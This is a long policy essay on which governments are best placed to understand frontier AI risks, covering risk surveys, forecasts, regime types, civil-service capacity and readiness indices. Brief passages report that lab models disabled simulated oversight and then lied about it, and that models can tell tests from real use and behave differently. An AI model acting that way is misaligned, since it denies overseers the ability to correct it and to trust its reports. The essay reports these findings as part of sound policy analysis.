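# Which governments are best placed to understand AI risks and decide well, and how to assess it

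## What it would mean for a government to understand AI risks

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies train these models, and governments deal with them through law, voluntary agreements and testing. A later minister can revise most government decisions about AI, such as a procurement rule or a research budget. A few are *pivotal decisions*, meaning that they have very large consequences and would be hard to undo. Such decisions become more likely as companies approach *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

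Whether a government would decide well depends on its understanding and its state capacity, which are easy to confuse. *Understanding* is knowing what AI can do, how it could cause harm, how uncertain this is and what evidence would change that assessment. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through staff, money, information and legal power. A government may have excellent scientists who see a danger coming but no statute that lets it act. It may also have sweeping powers and, because it lacks scientists, use them quickly on a mistaken view of the risk.

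### Three pivotal decisions

Suppose a company is two months into training a new model when early checks show a sharp rise in skills that would help someone design a pathogen. Ministers have to decide whether training continues. Stopping would delay the company and might end its lead over a foreign rival. Finishing would produce the model's *weights*, a file of numbers that a thief could copy and run. Officials cannot weigh these risks without some idea of what the early checks measured and how often such checks are wrong.

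Deciding whether to block a release is sometimes simpler, because a company that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it the following week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that open-weight models cannot be recalled once the developer publishes the weights, and that their safeguards are easier for users to remove. A minister needs to know which kind of release is proposed to judge whether the decision is pivotal.

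Accepting a treaty's verification terms is harder still. Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. The verification terms would settle which data centres inspectors may enter, which records they may read and how much notice they must give. Stricter terms make cheating harder but expose more military and commercial secrets. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work that developers do after the initial training, and from extra computing power at the time of use. A treaty that counted only the initial training would therefore restrain very little, even if both sides kept to it.

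These problems are harder to handle because AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed to harm.

### What could go wrong

Misuse is the best documented of the main risks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how far the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice.

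*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues say it would require a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, for instance through access to cloud computing or permission to execute code. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about it. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell well short of what loss of control would require, but developers have since replaced those systems with much stronger ones.

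Two further risks are more political. AI could concentrate power in the hands of whoever owns or commands the strongest systems, and it could bring states into conflict, through new weapons or a race in which each side deploys systems before they are safe. Neither risk has its own chapter in the international report, which has a narrower scope, so a government that relied on that report alone would have an incomplete understanding of AI risks.

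Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cover more of this ground. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. For each risk within their own field, they spread 100 points of probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did so once on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption of "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures. These five risks came out as the most severe:

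| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years, business as usual (95% interval) | Same, with pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
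| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Catastrophe" here means either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is a much milder claim than a 21% chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold, hundreds of millions of deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The order within the table means little, since the severity scores differ by five hundredths of a point and the intervals overlap. Saeri and colleagues also concede that their panel consisted of risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. The survey still shows that people who study AI risks for a living rate power centralisation about as severe as weapons, and expect ordinary countermeasures to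 leave much of both risks in place.

The public worries about other things. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. Elected governments hear these fears daily. The fears are not foolish. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with countermeasures. But a government that bases its list of risks on letters from the public will hear far less about stolen model weights.

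### What there is to know

Someone can know one part of this subject well and understand little of the rest. Knowledge of present capabilities and their trend goes out of date fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the evaluation group METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours and six minutes. The two figures may rest on different methods, but an official who had learned only the first was badly out of date by May. Models have kept improving since, so knowing the trend matters more than knowing the latest figure.

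Knowing how harm could arise means being able to trace the steps from a model to an injury and see where someone could intervene. An official who knows only that "AI might escape" can't do this. The three conditions for loss of control help because each suggests a different remedy. Researchers work on propensity, while a regulator can do more about permissions, by keeping a system away from power grids or bank transfers until there is better evidence about its behaviour.

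Understanding AI risks also means understanding how uncertain the pace of AI progress is. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically. It could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. A government that plans for only one of these futures has misunderstood the evidence, even if its prediction turns out to be correct.

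The stakes include what a country gives up by acting. AI already helps in medicine and scientific research, so a halt would also harm people, though nobody can identify them. Who bears the harm from AI also matters. Experts in the Delphi study judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed, and assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other standard-setters. Saeri and colleagues fear that both groups may become less effective at managing risk at the same time, since cautious companies lose ground to competitors and are tempted to press their governments for lighter rules.

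Understanding AI risks includes knowing which results the government has seen, which it has only heard about, and which nobody has seen. Officials can skip this part more easily than any other. Companies have reasons to keep important findings to themselves. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no problems can mean that the model is harmless or that it behaved differently because the prompt looked like a test.

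### From information to correction

Knowledge can affect a government's decision only if it reaches the people deciding. If a company plans to publish, in three weeks, the weights of a model with strong hacking skills, somebody in government has to obtain the test results before then, when the company may have no duty to hand them over. Specialists then have to work out what the results mean, and two competent advisers can read the same score and recommend opposite things. According to METR (2025), even specialists disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. To learn where they differ most, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

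The interpretation must then reach someone with the power to decide, in time and in words they can use. It may often fail to, because the officials who understand AI best seldom have authority over it (the expertise-authority gap). The decision-maker also needs a range of options. A minister who can only permit or ban a release will probably permit it, even though a two-month delay or a release through the company's own servers might have addressed the concern with little disruption. The chosen option needs a legal basis that will survive a challenge in court, and staff must carry out the order and check that the company complies. Finally, someone must compare what happened with what the advisers expected, and tighten or lift the order. This last step is no longer possible once the model's weights are public, which is a reason to hold the earlier steps to a higher standard.

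A failure at any of the seven links in this chain (information, expert interpretation, the decision-maker, the options, legal authority, action and correction) can spoil the result. Excellent analysis is useless if it arrives the day after publication, and a sound order without a legal basis may last only until the first hearing. As an illustration, if each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold 0.9⁷ of the time, or about 48%. The real figure could be higher, because a minister who doubts the official advice can phone an outside scientist, or lower, because a hiring freeze or a change of government can break several links at once.

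Most of these links take years to build. Winter and Bullock therefore conclude in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate before they know whether they will need to, by securing information from companies, building competent institutions and giving them flexible powers. They argue that optimists and pessimists about AI should agree on having this capacity, even if they disagree about how to use it. The argument is good for those who accept its premises, including that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years or so and that its benefits probably outweigh its risks. Their claim that this preparation would place only a negligible burden on companies is more doubtful, because their proposals include mandatory government testing. A government with this capacity would also still need to work out when to use it.

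### The yardstick problem

Governments cannot be graded by how close they come to the right view of AI risk, because nobody can say what that view is. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Even for a well-chosen panel, the central forecast has 26 years between its 25% and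 75% dates, and individual forecasts vary around it.

The panel was no more certain about AI's consequences. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The last two together put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at roughly one in three, so a government should prepare for it without assuming it will happen.

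The wording of a question also matters. The AGI question was about what the panellists themselves would one day agree on, which is not quite the same as what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, after a critic showed that an earlier write-up had mishandled a question of this kind.

People closest to the technology expect much more from AI, and much sooner, than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에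 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and notes that the two groups judged today's AI much alike. They disagreed about how AI's capabilities would develop, but in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

A government can't tell whether an AI company's staff are right just from their position. They see unreleased models and know the work from the inside, but they also chose to join the company, and many of them stand to gain if its products succeed.

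Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks the published dates of individual forecasters. Only one of them brought a date forward during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 did so. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures project, for example, moved theirs later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. A civil servant who held the popular forecast of late 2025 would have looked complacent by spring 2026, despite being no less informed than before.

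A government can understand AI risks without holding any particular forecast, but it needs to get some basic facts right. An official who believes that a company can recall published weights, or that passing a safety test proves a model safe, is wrong whichever forecast they hold. Beyond such facts, the better tests concern how a government reasons, and a well-informed sceptic should be able to pass them.

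One such test is to state the strongest opposing case in terms its supporters would accept. Another is to say in advance what would change the government's mind and what it would then do. A government might think, as some experts do, that loss of control is implausible because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It does well on these tests if its officials can explain why models that can tell when they are being tested are a problem for that view, and have written down which finding would lead them to restrict deployment. A government that is sure of disaster does badly if it cannot describe how disaster would come about or say what evidence would reassure it. It also helps if officials put numbers on their expectations, so that others can later check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

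Officials can also identify the source of their disagreements. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world that determine what kind of problem AI poses. Some are technical, such as how soon advanced systems will arrive and how hard they are to align with human intentions. Others concern who will build and deploy them, or when government action is likely to work. Rival policies rest on different beliefs about these parameters. For example, two ministries may argue for months over a licensing bill because they disagree about whether a foreign rival is one year behind or five, a question intelligence staff could investigate.

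These tests are fairer than asking whether a government agrees with the examiner. But staff can write both sides of an argument without the minister reading either, and a government can reason soundly and still be wrong about something very important. A good result is evidence of understanding, but it does not guarantee the right decision.

### How much a sign of understanding is worth

Outsiders can seldom observe how a government reasons, so they have to infer it from speeches, new institutions, budgets and published plans. The *diagnostic value* of each piece of evidence is how much more likely it is to appear if the government understands the risks than if it does not. The following example and its figures are invented.

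A leader's serious speech about the dangers of AI can be weak evidence that the government understands them, since a speechwriter can borrow the phrases. For example, if 30 out of 100 governments understand AI risks, and 80% of those that do and 60% of those that don't produce such a speech, there will be 24 speeches from the first group and 42 from the second. The chance that a government understands AI risks, given that its leader made the speech, is then 24 in 66, or about 36%, compared with 30% before the speech.

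Suppose instead that the observer finds an expert body, a public organisation that tests or studies frontier AI for the government, and that this one gets early access to models and briefs the head of government. Half of the governments that understand have one, and 10% of the others. That gives 15 and 7, so the original 30% rises to 15 in 22, or about 68%. The same calculation works for any sign:

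odds after the observation = odds before × (share of understanding governments that show the sign ÷ share of other governments that show it)

The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, for the speech and 50 ÷ 10, or 5, for the expert body. Fewer of the governments that understand the risks have an expert body than make the speech, but the body is far better evidence of understanding because governments that don't understand the risks rarely have one.

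The absence of a sign is also evidence, and its strength can differ from that of the sign itself. The probability drops to about 18% (6 of 34) for a government that makes no speech, and to about 19% (15 of 78) for one without such a body. The lack of a speech is therefore informative, even though a speech is nearly worthless as evidence.

Combining signs takes care because they may not be independent. If the speech and the expert body were independent both among governments that understand the risks and among those that don't, seeing both would raise the chance that a government understands to about 74%. But the expert body may well have drafted the speech, in which case the speech adds almost nothing. Readiness indices, which compare countries by combining many indicators of how prepared they are, can have the same problem on a larger scale. Signs also become less informative once governments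 learn that observers look for them. If enough governments set up an expert body for show that 30% of those that don't understand have one, instead of 10%, finding one raises the chance of understanding from the original 30% to only about 42%.

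## Reasons to expect some governments to decide better than others

The odds formula needs a starting figure, and the 30% in the example was only an illustration. An observer can use theory to choose a better one before reading any of a government's speeches. How well a government decides about AI should depend partly on whether the country hosts the leading developers, whether critics can speak freely, how good the civil service is, and how much the government uses AI itself.

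### Hosting the developers

The United States and China host the companies that train the most capable models, so their governments can intervene during training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer and cannot regulate the creation of models, though it may still influence how companies deploy them. For similar reasons, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict AI training.

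A host government can also learn more, because it can demand reports from companies and protect employees who come forward. Winter and Bullock describe a rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI, so a host can also choose not to collect this information. Winter and Bullock expect the European Union to learn much less about the most advanced models, because most of the developers are American. EU law also generally protects whistleblowers only when they report breaches of EU law, and a model can be dangerous without any such breach.

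But hosting gives a government reasons to misread what it learns. It could lose tax revenue and perhaps a military lead from a delay, and much of its information comes from companies that would lose money if it acted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Officials who have adopted such a goal will find it hard to accept evidence that it is unsafe.

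The best reply is that a host also has a strong interest in avoiding disaster. As Hastings-Woodhouse argues, an uncontrolled AI system would be extremely dangerous wherever it was built, so a government that understood this would see little point in winning a race to build one. This reply works only if the host's government understands the danger, which is still in question.

Evidence could refute either half of the argument. If officials in Washington or Beijing regularly learned of dangerous capabilities only when the public did, hosting leading AI companies would give them little information advantage. If a host government repeatedly held back its own leading company while a foreign rival was close behind, the motive to race would matter less than the argument assumes.

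### How bad news travels in democracies and autocracies

Democracies may judge better because more people take part. In *Democratic Reason*, Landemore (2009) argues that, other things being equal, open debate followed by majority vote will produce better decisions than rule by any smaller group. She reasons that larger groups usually have more *cognitive diversity*, meaning more ways of seeing a problem, searching for solutions and predicting results.

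She relies on a proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a randomly selected group of problem-solvers can outperform a team of the best individuals. The best tend to think alike, so they get stuck at the same point. The proof requires a hard problem, solvers who are all fairly able, and a group of more than a handful drawn from a large pool. It also requires that at least one solver in the pool could improve on any given wrong answer.

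For a prediction that a group makes by averaging its members' estimates, the effect of diversity is exact:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three advisers estimate how many months a foreign developer lags behind, and the correct answer is 9. They say 4, 10 and 22. Their squared errors average 65 and their estimates have a variance of 56, so the average of their estimates, 12 months, has a squared error of 65 − 56 = 9. Now suppose all three rely on the same company briefing and say 21, 22 and 23. Their squared errors average about 170 and the variance is less than 1, so averaging barely reduces the error.

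Landemore accepts that shared bias would defeat her argument, but thinks it unlikely to be severe in a liberal society with minimally competent voters. Her critics reply that voters make systematic errors about politics. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) also criticizes her heavy reliance on Hong and Page. It is especially doubtful that voters meet the requirement of being fairly able when the subject is AI, since few know what model weights are. And a few ministers, rather than voters, will decide whether to stop a training run, perhaps in secret. Hong and Page's results therefore support a varied panel of advisers at least as well as they support elections, and an autocrat could appoint such a panel.

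Elections also help by letting voters remove leaders who make mistakes. This is of limited use for pivotal decisions, because a new government cannot take back model weights that have already been released. For such decisions, the main advantage of democracy is probably that scientists, journalists and opposition politicians can object beforehand.

In autocracies, objections often fail to reach the top. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) studied leaked emails from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture, which monitored online complaints. The emails contained 643 internal reports from 2012 to 2014, covering 3,423 complaints, and showed which reports went up to the province. The department was more likely to pass on complaints about schools or pollution than complaints of wrongdoing by the prefecture's own government. It also tended to hold back complaints about counties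 whose leaders had ties to prefecture officials, while reporting those about other counties. It mostly left information out rather than falsifying it, and omissions are harder for a superior to detect or punish.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models how the problem can get worse. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator then values loyalty in subordinates more than competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

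There are good reasons to be less pessimistic. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argued in a talk to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that single-party communist regimes build many channels, from citizens' complaints to surveillance, to ease their shortage of information. Pan and Chen's evidence also concerns local corruption, where the officials who report have something to hide. News that a foreign model can design pathogens would threaten nobody's career in Beijing, but news that a laboratory under a party secretary's patronage had lost control of a system would threaten careers. A centralised state can also close a data centre within hours, without waiting for a court, though it can carry out a mistaken order just as fast.

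Democracies suppress bad news too. Jawaharlal Nehru set up outposts along India's disputed border with China in 1961, although his defence advisers feared that India could not hold them. Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam after repeated war games had suggested that bombing would not end North Vietnam's support for the insurgency. According to a review by the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* attributes such misjudgements more to the design of national security institutions than to regime type or the leader's personality. If Jost is right, whether an AI expert can contradict a general in front of the head of government matters more than whether the country holds elections.

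The case for democracy would look weak if Chinese leaders acted early on AI warnings that embarrassed their own officials, while elected governments ignored warnings that critics had already published.

### Distance from the race

Governments without leading developers might judge AI risks more fairly because they have no lead to protect. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) suggests that middle powers, which were never going to win the AI race, are free to ask different questions. Those questions are mainly about how to bring frontier AI into an economy and a government, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to judgments of risk. For example, a Canadian minister who hears that an American model is too dangerous to release does not have to worry about what a delay would do to Canada's largest company.

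The strongest reply comes from Leicht, one of the same people, who argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress. His main example is a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The rule put India in the second tier and divided the European Union between tiers, which threatened joint European projects. Leicht saw almost no public reaction from the governments affected. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, later negotiated a chip deal that would have been impossible under the rule, which the Trump administration rescinded. Leicht also reports that visits from the heads of AI companies made many European policymakers more suspicious of claims about rapid progress.

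This is weak evidence for a claim about dozens of countries. A government may stay quiet about an export rule because it has nothing to bargain with, even if it understands the rule. Leicht himself describes Britain as unusually aware of what AI progress implies, so a country outside the leading pair can still understand a good deal.

Distance also creates biases. Leicht points out that a country that expects to lose from AI may want to slow it down, for example by restricting exports of the machines that make advanced chips. A country that depends on foreign models may instead avoid voicing its concerns. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* shows how fragile access can be with a case from June 2026, when a US directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led the company to suspend them for everyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced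 AI, has published advice that allies such as Britain and Japan should help the United States against China in return for continued access. A government that follows this advice will be more reluctant to criticise the release of an American model.

One could test the argument by watching governments whose interests change. If a government rated AI risk lower soon after it won a large data centre, or higher after it lost access to a model, its distance was not making it impartial.

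### Staff, continuity and lobbying

A capable civil service should help under any political system, whether or not the country has AI developers of its own. Officials who have worked on AI for several years remember which tests missed something and which company assurances proved false. Winter and Bullock consider recruitment the most important factor in building a government's capacity, and think the United States and the European Union both do it badly. Private employers can pay many times a government salary. American hiring is also slow, and the EU faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Britain made hiring researchers from frontier AI companies a performance target for its AI Security Institute, and kept the target when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government.

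That kind of continuity is fragile. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry, at will. When Bullock (2026) restated the case for building capacity, a reader objected that assembling an expert staff is very hard under such conditions. Leaders sometimes have a motive to preserve these conditions, because officials who know enough to advise them well could also embarrass them.

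Expertise also affects how much lobbying distorts a government's view. If nobody in a ministry understands a safety evaluation, the company that wrote it will explain it to the minister. Independent staff can check the explanation, but after years of dealing with the same few companies, they too may come to share the companies' outlook or hope to work for them.

General competence may not carry over to AI. Winter and Bullock note that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. The agency had qualified staff. Well-run administrations rely on precedent, which works for pensions but works badly for a technology that keeps departing from it. Administrative quality would not be a reason to expect better decisions about AI if governments with excellent civil services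 were no quicker than others to correct outdated estimates of what AI can do, or if their rules followed industry's requests just as closely.

### Governments that use AI themselves

Officials might also understand AI better if they used it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and that the gap is dangerous. It cites evidence that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to relate to AI, and that the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian agencies. The causes are scarce technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, and officials who gain little from trying something new and may suffer if it fails. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. If AI capabilities grow faster than linearly, an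 agency that stays one year behind will fall further behind in what its tools can do.

In the most extreme scenario, which Vaintrob calls "state capacity collapse", the federal government becomes largely ineffective. AI-driven problems arrive faster than officials can analyse them, the extra work leaves less time for AI policy, and companies and AI systems take important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Vaintrob recommends preparing substitutes in advance, such as independent auditors, safety agreements made directly with companies, and new institutions in countries like Britain or the Netherlands. A crisis could also push agencies to rush advanced AI systems into use without proper testing. To address this, Vaintrob proposes teams of outside experts who could move into government at short notice.

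The case that AI tools help governments handle their workload is stronger than the case that they help governments make good decisions. A government can order a company to stop training a model without using AI, and Vaintrob grants that poor judgement and political polarisation could ruin a government's response even if it has excellent tools. But officials without good tools may not notice in time that such an order is necessary.

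It is less clear that using AI improves judgment about AI. Daily users quickly notice when a new model can do something the old one could not, so they are less likely to rely on outdated ideas of what AI can do. But using a model to draft memos tells them little about whether it could break into a power grid or behave differently when tested. Vaintrob warns that steady use could make decision-makers less alert to the risks, and that reliance on a few suppliers could weaken oversight of those companies.

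*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can reinforce autocrats' own ideologies at the expense of a more accurate picture of the world. Bad data makes this worse. A system trained on the reports in Pan and Chen's study, for example, would underestimate corruption in well-connected counties. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that any system for predicting threats also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold produces false alarms and public anger, and a high one misses real dangers, so even with better data someone would have to choose between these risks.

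A ministry could test whether using AI helps officials understand it by giving frontier models to a random half of its policy staff and, a year later, asking all the staff to forecast what the next models will be able to do. If the users' forecasts were no more accurate than the others', or only more confident, adoption might still be worthwhile for efficiency, but it would be no reason to trust the government's judgment about AI.

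### Preparing for many futures or acting on one

Governments also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Some might act on the forecast they find most convincing. Winter and Bullock instead recommend preparing first, an approach they call "radical optionality". They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation while avoiding heavy regulation for now.

One argument for letting agencies update legal definitions is the poor record of laws that rely on predictions about technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping just before personal computers made it mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.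 An agency with power to update the definition could have responded much sooner than a legislature.

Someone who expects disaster soon can reply that waiting is itself a gamble, because the government may not recognise the moment to act. Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that dangerous systems arrive. Doing nothing costs 100 units if they do, so the expected cost is about 33. Restricting AI now prevents that harm but wastes 30 units if the danger never comes, for an expected cost of 20. Preparing costs 2 units, and the rest depends on *r*, the chance that a prepared government notices the danger and stops it in time:

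expected cost of preparing = 2 + ⅓ × (1 − *r*) × 100

When *r* is 90%, preparing leads to a loss of about 5 and is clearly the best option. When *r* is 48%, as in the earlier illustration of the seven-link chain, the loss is about 19, and preparing is hardly better than restricting at once. Below 46%, preparing is worse than restricting at once. Keeping options open is therefore most valuable to governments that already decide fairly well. A government that doubts it can act in time has a reason to commit itself earlier, for instance through a rule that takes effect automatically when a model passes a specified test.

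The calculation leaves out false alarms, which raise the further objection that officials with new powers may look for occasions to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. Their case would be much weaker if governments with good information and trained staff still failed to act on clear warning signs, or acted no sooner than unprepared governments.

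### If the government builds the AI

A government could go much further and bring AGI development into a single project under its control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the United States will do this, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. The main advantage for decision-making is that news of a dangerous result would no longer have to pass from a company to the government.

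Information would still have to travel up through the project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, describes how it could. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability listed in advance. Urgent warnings would use a channel modelled on CRITIC, a US system for critical intelligence that in its first year cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed could have a representative argue their case without naming them. Leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model.

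But the government would then be judging its own work. The officials in charge would have staked their careers on success, much like the prefecture officials who kept complaints from the province. Secrecy would shut out most of the scientists and journalists who might spot a mistake, and the remaining advisers could easily come to make the same errors. A board can counter this only if its members are free to say no. The strongest evidence of that freedom would be a project that stopped on the advice of its own technical staff while its leaders believed a rival was catching up.

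## Country indices of AI readiness and state capacity

Theory gives reasons to expect more from some kinds of government, but it cannot show whether Canada is better prepared than Brazil. Readiness indices try to make such comparisons by grading or scoring countries on facts such as whether they have an AI law or train their officials. Most are about how well a country could benefit from AI. The newest, from November 2026, is about the risks of frontier AI, and its rules are explained in enough detail for outsiders to apply them.

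### The 24-country assessment

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, grades 24 countries on how ready they are to address frontier AI risks. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The writing group came from those two Beijing institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Conference's own staff. Contributors included people at Chinese AI developers, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, and at foreign organisations, such as SaferAI and the University of Southampton. Most of the people who graded China therefore work there. Sceptical readers can at least check the grades, because the appendix gives the rule for each one and the kind of source behind it.

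The assessment has six dimensions: institutions and organisation; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring, early warning and response; accountability; and international coordination and capacity building. These contain 22 indicators, which are made up of 130 yes-or-no questions. To answer them, the assessors searched for evidence up to 31 August 2026 in public sources, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. Actions, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, generally counted only if they dated from 2024 or later.

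The answers place each indicator in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The assessors describe S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They publish each country's 22 tiers but do not add them up, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking.

| Indicator (shortened) | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | about two-thirds |
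| Monitoring risks | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
| Coordination between agencies, and dedicated regulators | more than half |
| Taking part in international bodies | more than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | nearly half |
| Independent verification | more than 40% |
| Incident response and recovery | about 40% |
| Red teaming and system-level testing | under 40% |
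| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | about a third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | under 30% |
| Incident reporting | about a quarter |
| Control of deployment | about a fifth |

Countries do best at writing standards and rules, and worse at red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The assessors attribute this to red teaming's need for specialist teams, tools and steady funding.

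Incident reporting affects whether information reaches a government. To be placed in tier A on this measure, a country needs an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record of having handled one. About three-quarters of the countries lack public evidence of at least one of these. A minister in such a country might learn from a newspaper that a company had nearly lost control of a system.

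Control of deployment comes closest to a pivotal decision. A country reaches tier A only if it has arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system and an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since the start of 2024. The test is demanding, but it is weak evidence about severe risks because orders from data-protection authorities count. A country can pass by having once restricted a chatbot over privacy. A government that has strong powers but has had no occasion to use them cannot get above B.

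High-income countries did substantially better overall than the other two income groups, which had similar results but different weaknesses. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had made progress on institutions and monitoring but lagged on accountability and international coordination. The lowest-income group was weakest in technical safety and accountability. It consists only of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so each country makes up a third of the group's average, which describes none of them well.

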